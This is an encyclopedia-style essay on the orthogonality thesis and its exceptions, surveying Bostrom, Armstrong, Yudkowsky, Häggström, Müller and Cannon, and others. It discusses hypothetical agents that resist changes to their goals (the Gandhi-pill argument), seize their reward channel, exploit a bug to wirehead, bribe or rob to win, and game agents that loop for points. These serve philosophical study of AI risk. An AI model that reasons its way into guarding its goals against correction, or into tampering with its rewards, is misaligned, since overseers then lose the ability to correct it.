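# Goals that high intelligence cannot stably coexist with

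## The orthogonality thesis and the exceptions its authors allowed

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, where a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The name and the standard wording come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). People mostly use the thesis to warn that nobody can conclude that a machine will want anything kind, or even anything a human would find sensible, just because it is very clever.

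The best-known defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept exceptions to it. They allow that some goals cannot be combined with high intelligence, or cannot stay combined with it for long, and that some cannot be combined with low intelligence. There is dispute over how many such goals exist and whether they include any that people have reason to care about.

### What Bostrom means by intelligence

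Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, regardless of whether the ends are any good. One of his examples is a machine whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If the machine became smarter, it would find better sampling methods, notice that the tide shifts sand between counts, and perhaps work out that it needs more sensors and should keep tourists away. Nothing in that improvement would give it a reason to stop counting. It might well understand that people find the project pointless, but this would matter to its plans only so far as it affected the count.

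Bostrom pictures intelligence and motivation as two axes at right angles on a graph, with a logically possible agent at each point. He adds in a note that an agent with a given goal may be logically possible but still very hard to build. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the similarly modest claim that training a system to excel at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare, the moral good or an aversion to power.

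The narrow definition rules out many apparent counterexamples. Bostrom borrows one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and Bostrom sees no need to dispute that, because the man could still plan flawlessly. So a goal, however foolish or wicked, counts as an exception only if having it conflicts with being good at prediction and planning.

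### Hume, and why the thesis does not need him

Bostrom compares his thesis with David Hume's account of motivation. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason discovers what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market, and without some such desire the total would not matter to him. On this view, an agent needs desires to choose its goals and beliefs to work out how to reach them, and beliefs alone never produce a desire. If that is right, an agent could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal.

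Hume allowed that a desire can be unreasonable in two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead the agent to choose means that will not work. He thought that even then the fault properly lies in the judgement, not the desire, but the desire still ends when the judgement is corrected. He wrote that he might want a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and stop wanting it once someone convinces him that he is mistaken. One could reply that he wanted the fruit only for its taste, so he lost a means and kept his end. It is harder to say whether a *final* goal can rest on a mistake in the same way.

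The philosopher John Danaher describes what he calls the motivating belief objection, in a passage that *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's later book, reproduces at length. According to this objection, certain true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, and more intelligent agents have more true beliefs, so a sufficiently intelligent agent must have some goals and cannot have others. If there are also moral facts, and beliefs about them are among the motivating ones, then a superintelligence would act morally. A follower of Hume would block the objection by denying that beliefs motivate on their own.

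Plenty of philosophers do not follow Hume, though, and Bostrom does not want the thesis to stand or fall with him. He gives three ways in which it could be true anyway:

- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent could be superb at planning and lack whatever further faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully.
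- Someone might build a powerful optimising system so alien that it contains nothing that works like a human belief or desire.

Danaher expects a staunch moral realist to reject the appeal to strong desires, on the grounds that moral beliefs would override those desires. He finds the point about missing beliefs harder to defeat, because Bostrom need only say that great intelligence *may* exist without them. One participant in the reading group thought Bostrom was splitting hairs, since saying that other desires can always outweigh the motivating beliefs is close to saying that Hume was nearly right. That seems fair, but Bostrom's argument still allows a reader to reject Hume without rejecting orthogonality.

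### What Bostrom and Armstrong set aside

Bostrom lists some constraints on the thesis just before he states it. He gives them only a few sentences and warns that they should not obscure the main idea.

Bostrom's first exception is that a very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold very complex motivations. A thermostat, for example, could not store a novelist's goals.

Bostrom also suggests that for an agent to have a set of motivations, those motivations may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes. A treatise on ethics stored on a machine's disk does not give the machine a goal if no part of the machine consults it when choosing what to do. Integrating the treatise takes processing power and perhaps intelligence.

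The remaining constraint concerns minds that can modify themselves. An intelligent mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid", Bostrom writes, might not stay intelligent for very long. He calls this a dynamical constraint. Unlike limits on memory and processing, which affect whether an agent can have a goal at all, it applies to an agent that already has both the goal and the intelligence but may act to make itself less intelligent.

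Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended the thesis a year later but took the exceptions further. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), he wrote, "The Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false." His oddest example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a true statement, called its Gödel statement, that the system itself cannot prove. Armstrong does not spell out how the example works, but the idea seems to be that whenever the agent becomes more intelligent, its goal shifts to the Gödel statement of a still more intelligent version.

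Armstrong's other examples are plainer: an agent that wants to be much less efficient, and one that wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. He excludes both because he counts their goals as referring to the agent's own intelligence, the first directly and the second indirectly. The second example shows that the boundary is a bit blurry. An agent that just wants to impress its neighbours, who happen to like dull company, has the same reason to make itself duller, although its goal does not mention intelligence.

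Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. His restricted thesis is that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence. This is a claim about possible states, and he does not try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely over time. He also separates agents that could exist in theory from agents that people could build. For buildable agents, he says that his results make the restricted thesis more likely but do not prove it, so he sets out to prove the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on what final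 goals such an agent could have.

Armstrong does not count hopeless goals as exceptions. An agent can want to disprove *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer B from A together with "if A then B", while staying within classical logic. It would quickly see that it has to prove classical logic inconsistent. Armstrong remarks that mathematicians have occasionally tried to do this.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, handles hopeless goals differently. Yudkowsky claims that agents are as tractable as their goals. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd for any amount of money, so an agent's failure to do it is not evidence for or against the thesis. Yudkowsky also concedes that the thesis is not universal. He excludes goals that require a particular way of thinking and not just a result, such as making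 paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. This exclusion is wider than Armstrong's, because a goal can require a way of reasoning without referring to the agent's intelligence.

### Four questions under one name

When people disagree about orthogonality, they are often answering different questions. At least four are in play:

- Can the goal and the high intelligence exist together in one agent at a single moment?
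- Can they stay together while the agent learns, reflects and modifies itself?
- Could an agent with both come about by any realistic route, such as training, evolution or deliberate design?
- Could such an agent be as efficient as agents with other goals and the same resources?

Armstrong's restricted thesis mainly concerns which goals an intelligent agent can have at a single moment. One commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 9* thought this version was obviously true, but objected that arguments about dangerous self-improving machines need the stronger claim that arbitrary values can stably coexist with growing intelligence. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, makes a similar objection by distinguishing "logical" from "empirical" orthogonality. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds,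 but denies that one is a plausible result of real training, self-modification and competition. The distinction is useful, but "empirical" covers durability, origin and efficiency together, and a goal could do well on one of these and badly on another.

Readers can also easily mistake a claim about possibility for one about likelihood. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes some of this confusion to the language of Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers, since "orthogonal" suggests statistical independence to many readers. In an informal poll that accompanied the post, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and an early comment may have swayed the second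 poll, so the results show little beyond the fact that the wording matters.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, because making paperclips is a tractable task, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needs no special complication and has no defect in its ability to reflect on itself, so it can be as capable as the task allows. In the comments, he proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser can be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about equal in technology. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that such an agent is possible but differed widely with Yudkowsky on how much its goal would reduce its efficiency. He had been assuming a stricter standard, on which relative efficiency approaches 100% as systems become more sophisticated.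 He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was far too high even if 50% efficiency were enough, though at that level he would at least say "very likely".

### Why goals last by default

People usually expect a goal to last because of an argument that Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent that wants some outcome will do more to bring it about in the future if it still wants it then. So its present goal gives it a reason to prevent changes to that goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees that he would then commit murders, and he does not want people murdered.

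The argument does not require the agent to think that its goal is justified, or to feel any attachment to it. It also applies only to final goals, since any competent agent will keep revising its subgoals as it learns. And Bostrom lists circumstances in which an agent may change even its final goals on purpose:

- It may want to show others that it has a certain goal, for instance the goal of keeping its promises, so that they will trust it in a deal.
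- Others may care what its goals are, which can give it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that compassion moves.
- Part of its goal may cost more to store and process than that part is ever likely to be worth.

Goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to preserve its goals, but other reasons can outweigh it. It also does not give the agent the ability to preserve them. An agent might badly want to keep its goal while redesigning its own mind and still change the goal by mistake.

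Now consider the goal "be stupid". At a single moment it seems compatible with any amount of intelligence, and Armstrong allows that one could argue as much. But it will not last in an intelligent mind that can modify itself. Goal-content integrity is no help here, because what it gives the agent is a reason to protect the *goal*. The agent can go on wanting to be stupid right up to the point where it succeeds, and what it loses is the intelligence. (A mind with no access to its own workings might just stay brilliant and frustrated.)

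Armstrong finds it hard to see how an agent that wants to be stupid could have become intelligent, since it would be unlikely to improve itself. Someone else could have built it that way, or the desire could have appeared in a mind that was already intelligent, so such an agent is unlikely but not impossible. While it remained intelligent, it could plan as well as any other agent, since thoroughly disabling a sophisticated mind may take some skill. The goal "be stupid" can therefore coexist with high intelligence temporarily, but not lastingly. The sand counter doesn't have this problem, because a better mind is useful for counting.

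### Three classes of exception

The exceptions fall into three classes. Some goals require the agent to be ignorant or unintelligent, like the goal of never finding out how one's favourite novel ends. Some are too complex for the agent to represent or use, like Armstrong's example of a goal whose representation fills five planets. Others are defined in terms that a better reasoner would abandon, like the goal of pleasing a spirit that turns out not to exist.

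The complexity of a goal is mainly a limit on weak minds. Bostrom points out that simple systems lack the memory for complicated goals, and a larger mind has room for more of them. Armstrong's extreme cases involve goals that even a powerful agent couldn't hold, but those goals have to be absurdly large.

Neither the constraints Bostrom lists before the thesis nor Armstrong's two exclusions cover goals whose terms the agent has abandoned. Hume came close with his remark about desires founded on things that do not exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that an agent that changes its ontology (the kinds of things and states its model of the world contains) might have to carry its old goal over into the new ontology. A participant in the reading group gave the example of a machine that people set running in the 1800s with a goal defined in terms of classical physics, and that then discovers quantum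 mechanics. Nobody gave it a rule for what its goal means in the new physics, so what it does next might depend on quirks of its code.

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, likewise treats self-referential contradictions and a challenge from physics, which he credits to Max Tegmark, as separate problems. They do seem separate, since the agent that wants to be stupid knows exactly what its goal requires, while the machine from the 1800s has every reason to keep its goal but must first work out what keeping it would now involve.

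## The view that the exceptions are few and harmless

Armstrong and Yudkowsky admit that the orthogonality thesis has exceptions but discuss them only briefly. They think one can list the exceptions and set them aside, and the thesis will still cover nearly every goal that anyone would worry about. Armstrong argues for this mainly by listing what someone who disagrees would have to believe. Yudkowsky argues for it by asking what people could do if someone paid them enough.

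### Armstrong's argument from the costs of denial

Armstrong wrote his paper to challenge the assumption that a clever enough machine would work out the right morality by itself. In a forum draft, he said the paper would succeed if it forced people who assume this to give positive arguments for their view.

He begins with idealised agents. He pairs any goal whose achievement can be measured with a signal that gives a reward when the world reaches the desired state, then gives that signal to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reward maximiser. AIXI does at least as well as any other agent, up to a finite constant, and works the same way whichever reward signal it gets. No computer could run AIXI, but some computable approximations to it also accept any reward signal.

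Armstrong next imagines giving such a super-agent the job of designing an agent that could exist in our world, with limited memory and computing power, and that would accomplish the super-agent's goal. The super-agent would use its intelligence to find the most effective design. Armstrong says it doesn't matter that the super-agent is impossible, because the question is only whether the design could exist.

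So someone who denies orthogonality has to say that for some goal G, no efficient real-world agent with goal G can exist. Armstrong draws out what else that person is committed to:

- A designer who wanted G and had unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design an efficient agent that wanted it too.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and enormous resources, and so would any alien society.
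- A rich society that badly wanted to achieve G itself could not do so. (Armstrong is treating the society as a kind of algorithm.)
- No pattern of reinforcement learning could train such an agent, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

Armstrong finds all of this extraordinarily hard to believe, especially the claim about a society that wants G. In the draft he added that we can take the theoretical case as established until somebody names such a G and argues strongly for it.

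This is persuasive for paperclips. But Armstrong himself says that the later claims all follow from the first, so anyone with a good reason to accept the first also has a good reason to accept the rest. If G is the goal of never learning any arithmetic, it isn't strange that no designer, school or evolutionary history could produce a brilliant engineer who achieves it. The list makes denial look implausible only for goals that one already expected an efficient agent to be able to have.

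The step from the ideal designer to the real agent also has a gap. The super-agent would find the best possible design for goal G, but that design might still be rather poor. AIXI is a slightly awkward starting point because it maximises reward. A version rewarded for making diamonds would presumably take over the reward channel if that were easier. Arbital notes that AIXI-tl, a computable version, can only pursue direct functions of its sensory data, and that reworking it to pursue diamonds in the world would not be easy. So these agents show that intelligence can serve any measurable task, which is slightly weaker than showing that it can go with any final goal.

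Armstrong distinguishes two ways of opposing his view about the superintelligent machines that people might actually build. "Convergence" is the claim that all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the weaker claim that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. He points out that if convergence were true, then for most goals G, a builder who wanted G would always fail to pass it on to a machine, even if the builder knew about the danger and did everything possible to prevent it. He also repeats an online commenter's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

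Armstrong concedes that his argument works less well against incompleteness. This matters because someone who thinks there are many exceptions believes in incompleteness and need not believe in convergence.

His argument about Oracles answers that person better. An Oracle is a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a certain policy would lead to. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask about each of its options and choose the one that best served G. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies this must claim either that nobody could build an Oracle or that an agent with the wrong goal somehow couldn't use its predictions. The argument seems right for any goal that better predictions help with, but an Oracle is no use to an agent whose goal forbids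 it to hear the answers.

### Yudkowsky's test: what if someone paid you?

Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis would be true even if the only possible paperclip maximiser were a huge, complicated machine that had to stop itself from noticing how pointless paperclips are. In the strong form, he claims that the agent needs neither the extra complexity nor the self-deception.

Arbital supports the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble asking how many paperclips a plan would produce and how to find plans that produce more. They would keep growing food, because starving people make fewer paperclips, and they would do scientific research for as long as it helped. An agent that wanted paperclips without being paid for them would face the same questions, and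 they would be no harder. So if you, or a superintelligent version of you, could work out how to bring about an outcome for money, an agent that wants the outcome for its own sake can be at least as good at it.

Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* argues that an agent which loves resources for their own sake would have little advantage over one that gathers them only to make paperclips, because any competent agent already plans through long chains of means. To make paperclips, an agent needs matter, so it explores space, so it builds probes, so it lays rails for a cart of titanium, and eventually it pushes a particular lever. At each step it must avoid wrecking the plans further up the chain. An agent that couldn't do this couldn't build a factory or even walk across a room. Most of the thinking goes into tasks such as designing probes and factories,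 and that work is much the same whether the agent hoards the matter or turns it into paperclips.

Yudkowsky does not want the thesis to be true by definition, so he says what would count against it. One such finding would be that an agent that wants paperclips must be less intelligent than an agent that is only paid to make them. Another would be that questions like "How can I make sure that I go on wanting this?" are especially hard for every goal except being nice to all sapient life. He does not let a defender dismiss those difficulties by calling the goal intractable.

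Some goals are intractable. Suppose an agent wants the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state to be zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a function that scrambles any data into a string of 512 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make it produce a chosen value. Even if someone offered us a fortune, we would have no idea how to achieve this goal. The test therefore excludes it, along with the goal of making the number of apples both even and odd. But this doesn't show that an intelligent agent can't *have* either goal.

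Goals that dictate a way of thinking fall outside the test for a different reason. The test offers payment for a result and assumes that the result is the same whatever the agent's motive. That assumption fails when the goal includes the motive. If someone offers you a million dollars to help a stranger with no thought of reward, you may well help the stranger, but you will have trouble doing it without thinking of the money. Yudkowsky's own example, about the motive for making paperclips, is deliberately silly, but he may have excluded more than it suggests. People also want to act out of love or make up their minds fairly, and those goals are partly about how one thinks.

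### Why the remainder is supposed to be enough

Yudkowsky wants the thesis to support two practical claims: that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that people could botch the attempt and end up with an AI that would not decide to be nice of its own accord. For both claims, it would be enough if at least one nice goal and some harmful ones were compatible with high intelligence, even if other goals were not.

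Armstrong gives the thesis an even smaller role. He says its relevance to AI designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence will not guarantee good goals, so they must add those goals carefully. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives it a similarly limited role, as one premise in an argument for catastrophic risk. That argument also needs the premises that AI agents will tend to seek power as a means to their ends and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be extremely dangerous.

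This view successfully defends the warning. The exceptions would defeat it only if they included practically all harmful goals, and none that Armstrong or Yudkowsky lists comes close to covering that many. The goal of making paperclips, for example, falls outside them because it doesn't mention the agent's intelligence, can be written down briefly and doesn't restrict how the agent reasons.

The hopeful claim that people could build a nice AI is less secure. Even a few exceptions could do a lot of harm if they included human-friendly goals, and Christiano thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be an exception.

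### The emptiness dilemma

Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on the Arbital article, suspected that defenders of the thesis argue for a version that is true but useless, then switch without noticing to one that is useful but implausible when they want to draw conclusions from it.

The example was circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. If it has an apple, it will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. It can repeat this until it runs out of pennies. Defenders had told Geraschenko that there is no arbitrarily powerful agent with preferences like these, because "goal space" excludes them.

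But then the thesis needs a definition of goal space. If goal space means whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is only that powerful agents can have any goal that powerful agents can have. If it means whatever goals our current understanding of intelligence does not exclude, the thesis is substantive but likely false, because a better understanding would probably exclude more.

Yudkowsky replied that circular preferences are a problem only for the crudest of his arguments, which appeals to the sheer number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, then the claim "no mind has this property" has 2 to the power of a million chances to be false. He regards this argument as a way of loosening people's intuitions, and he thinks his later arguments, such as the one about Gandhi, do not support circular preferences. He also did not see why the example mattered,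 since if we restrict the thesis to agents with noncircular preferences, there should still be both a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser.

Geraschenko answered that circular preferences were only meant to illustrate how something can look possible because mind space is so large, yet be impossible for an unrelated reason. Similarly, there are infinitely many whole numbers, but none has two different prime factorisations. Geraschenko thought there were probably theorems showing that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

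The view can escape the charge of emptiness because Yudkowsky's payment test defines a goal without mentioning which goals powerful agents can have. Roughly, a goal is a result that somebody could pay you to bring about. Circular preferences fail this test because, whichever fruit the agent ends up with, it likes another better, so there is no result to pay for. Armstrong's argument also leaves out circular preferences, although he doesn't say so, because a reward is a number, and three numbers cannot each be bigger than the next in a circle.

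Under a looser definition of a goal, the fruit-swapper would have one after all, which is to swap fruit in a circle. Armstrong observed in his draft that any agent that makes a finite number of decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function, a numerical scoring of how things go. But if any behaviour counts as pursuing a goal, then "any goal" means very little, so defenders do better to define goals by results.

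The other half of the dilemma remains. A goal that passes the payment test is coherent, and somebody could work out how to pursue it, but there might still be a theorem that agents above a certain level of power cannot keep it. Yudkowsky's reply gives some reason to think that such theorems would not apply to the goals he needs, but it gives no reason to think that no such theorems exist.

### What Gandhi's pill does and doesn't prove

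Yudkowsky's main argument that goals can last is an analogy with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to rewrite itself to care about sapient life, because it would foresee that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

A possible objection is that the same argument would give people a reason not to change their beliefs, since someone who thinks the sky is green expects a future self who thinks it is blue to be wrong. Yudkowsky answers that an agent that understands its own sensors expects them to show different things in different possible worlds, so it wants to look and update its beliefs. But an agent that wants paperclips does not expect to get more of them by making that desire depend on what a sensor shows.

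Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and its utility function for the next step. It keeps its current utility function, $u_t$, by choosing $u_{t+1} = u_t$. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any change at any time. They conclude that the option of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and evaluates them with its *current* utility function.

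They give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1. It discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility function to a constant 1. If it judges the future by the utility function it will have afterwards, using the bug is the best action available, and it never needs to win another game. But for agents that meet both conditions, they prove that *every* optimal policy leaves the goal essentially unchanged along the course the agent actually follows. An earlier result had shown only that some optimal policy does.

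The goal's stability therefore depends on how the agent evaluates its future, and high intelligence does not guarantee that it will do this in the right way. Intelligence could even make things worse, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to find the bug. The proof also does not cover some of the hardest cases. Everitt and colleagues assume that utility depends only on what the agent does in the world and what it perceives, and never on its changes to itself. Their model cannot express the goal of having a simpler mind for its own sake, so they set aside much the same self-referential goals as Armstrong does.

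*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter suspected that this was a dispute about words. If an entity cares about something the way Gandhi cares about avoiding murder, the commenter would call that a terminal goal.

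Whether Gandhi would take the pill is a separate question from whether taking it would be irrational. For orthogonality, it is enough that there could be an agent that chooses by its present goal, as the better-designed agents in Everitt and colleagues' model do. Such an agent will turn down the pill whether or not rationality requires it to. But the timing problem does count against the view that means-ends rationality by itself obliges an agent to keep its goals.

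Even a stable goal might hold an agent back. Geraschenko pointed out at the end of the exchange that the Gandhi argument implies that self-modifying agents will try to preserve their preferences, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent that preserved its circular preferences, for example, would keep paying for fruit.

Yudkowsky's best evidence on this comes from research on "tiling agents", mathematical designs for agents that build successors with the same goals, which can then build further successors. These designs place no restriction on the goal, but they are far from practical. According to Arbital, the latest ones as of early 2017 needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. If a design needs $2^{2^n}$ steps, going from n = 5 to n = 6 raises the number of steps from about 4 billion to about 18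 billion billion.

Yudkowsky argues that a sceptic would have to believe that researchers can find the shortcuts that make such designs practical for some goals but not for others. Armstrong similarly argues from what denying the thesis would commit someone to. Both arguments make it hard to believe that goals differ greatly in this way, but neither shows that they don't differ at all.

Arbital considers a hypothetical agent that wants a rich kind of flourishing and needs 5% more computation to pursue it, perhaps because it has to make sure that none of its own processes are sentient. The agent should do the extra computation. It could avoid it by building helpers that only want to hoard resources, but they would never give the resources back. This is a good reason to think that a competent agent with the more demanding goal could exist. Whether it could keep up with a rival whose goal needs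 less computation depends on the actual size of the difference, and the 5% is only a supposition.

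## The view that goals and beliefs depend on each other more widely

Several critics think that what an agent understands affects what it can go on wanting, and that the exceptions Armstrong and Yudkowsky set aside are only some of the cases where this happens. In their view, the agent that wants to be stupid is an unusually obvious one.

### Agents belong to the world they want to change

Armstrong's restricted thesis leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. The embedding argument tries to make that class much bigger:

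- A goal about the physical world concerns whatever the world contains, and the world contains the agent.
- A powerful agent makes a large difference to the world, so it cannot plan well without taking account of itself.
- Therefore nearly every goal about the physical world refers indirectly to the agent's own intelligence, and the thesis holds in full only for closed worlds like a chessboard.

A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible is part of the world it acts on, unlike a chess program, which does not appear on its own board. The machine contains metal that could become paperclips, and its plans have to allow for what it will think and do later.

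A machine whose goal is to make real paperclips already has a reason to keep its model of the world accurate. It counts paperclips with that model and, if it is clever enough, could alter the model to show a higher number. Someone defending the view could argue that the machine must therefore also want an accurate model, which would seem to restrict its goals. But its present model predicts that falsifying the count would produce no paperclips, so it can value accuracy simply as a means of making them.

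In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012), the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon denies that the constraints Bostrom lists are weak. He points out that an agent can undermine itself by changing its surroundings as well as its own mind, so he widens the constraint on self-modifying minds to cover any goal that directly or indirectly undermines the agent. He says there are innumerable such goals. In *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (2015), he gives the example that a mind that urgently wants to annihilate its environment might not stay intelligent for long. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), he notes that Bostrom's later book no longer calls the constraints weak. Cannon thinks that, strictly speaking, they defeat the thesis.

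But "innumerable" goals could still be a small share of all possible goals, just as the powers of ten are infinitely many but rare among the whole numbers. And an agent that wants to annihilate its environment needs its intelligence only until it has done so, so the fact that it won't last doesn't protect anyone who lives there. Lincoln Cannon isn't reassured either. He thinks that possible minds differ in their goals far more than our experience of humans and animals suggests, and that it would be careless to expect a superintelligence to have goals compatible with ours.

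The best reply to the embedding argument is that a goal can involve the agent without limiting its intelligence much. A paperclip maximiser has to count itself as metal, so it may melt itself down last, but this gives it no reason to be less intelligent before then. Even an agent whose goal does limit its own mind may be able to build a separate machine without that limit. For example, an agent that wants paperclips and also wants its own mind to stay simple could build a highly intelligent machine to design them. That machine would still have to take account of itself and its maker, but its intelligence would not be limited. This would not work if the goal forbids great intelligence anywhere, or if the agent is too simple to build a helper that shares its goal. The embedding argument therefore establishes that very many goals involve the agent, but only some of them restrict how intelligent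 it can be.

### General intelligence and the questioning of goals

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the thesis is true of one kind of intelligence and false of another. (This Cannon is Michael, not Lincoln.) They reconstruct the usual argument for catastrophic risk like this:

- People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
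- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true if we read each in the right way. The premise about control concerns *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but more of it. The premise about goals concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is Bostrom's narrow sense of the word. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow. They assume Bostrom's "more or less" is there to exclude paradoxes, such as goals that imply reducing one's intelligence, so their objection does not depend on the exceptions he admitted.

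They then try using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, they find the premise about goals hard to believe, because humans can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. A mind that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain should be able to do so too. If it means only instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would be as dangerous as the premise about control requires. A chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But a mind that can do that should also be able to ask whether winning matters. An adult playing chess with a young child may see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

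Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who believe in the risk suppose that it could work out that bribing its opponent would win the game, and that robbing a bank would pay for the bribe. But they also suppose that it could not come to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

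Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI might sometimes reflect on its final goal, but expects goal-content integrity to keep it from changing that goal. A paperclip maximiser would judge even the goal of preserving ecosystems by how many paperclips adopting it would produce.

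He does allow for special cases. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds, but promise to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser would accept because that would leave more paperclips in existence.

Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true, and applies this to the thoughts that the Go program supposedly can't have. An intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence prevents it from believing that it is. If "better" means "wins more games" to the Go program, the program can consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking one, other things being equal, and correctly conclude that it isn't.

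Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if there were an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and have to follow. He also admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a stable final goal of making paperclips is possible, which is part of what is in dispute.

His reply still shows that the line is not arbitrary. A machine whose goal is to win has a reason to work out what else would help it win, but it usually has no reason to examine whether winning should be its goal. The reply leaves open whether anyone could train a machine to be brilliant at the first without making it inclined to do the second.

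Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, says that a critic of the view that intelligence and goals are independent would need to show that an agent must have specific final goals in order to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. Showing that a superintelligence must be good at moral reasoning would not be enough, since it could write excellent ethics papers without caring about morality. Dung sees some evidence for independence in reinforcement learning, where engineers can train a system to excel at collecting more or less any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended.

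Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad real-world competence of a superintelligence. He discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may have a common root. If so, it might be hard to remove a system's moral responsiveness without damaging its intelligence. That would be the kind of dependence between goals and beliefs that this view requires, though Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence must be moral.

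*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defines intelligence as optimising within a goal and wisdom as asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. These definitions don't settle the matter, because Müller and Cannon could accept them and still doubt that a machine could have that much intelligence without any wisdom.

### The problem of knowing what is relevant

Müller and Cannon connect the ability to step outside a game with the frame problem, roughly the problem of how a mind decides what is relevant to its situation. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses the frame problem to make a broader argument. He argues that an intelligent agent without values could not decide what is worth attending to, because real decisions involve so many interacting variables that no physical computer could evaluate all their combinations. He thinks that large language models absorb human values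 along with human knowledge by learning statistical patterns from human writing, and he concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

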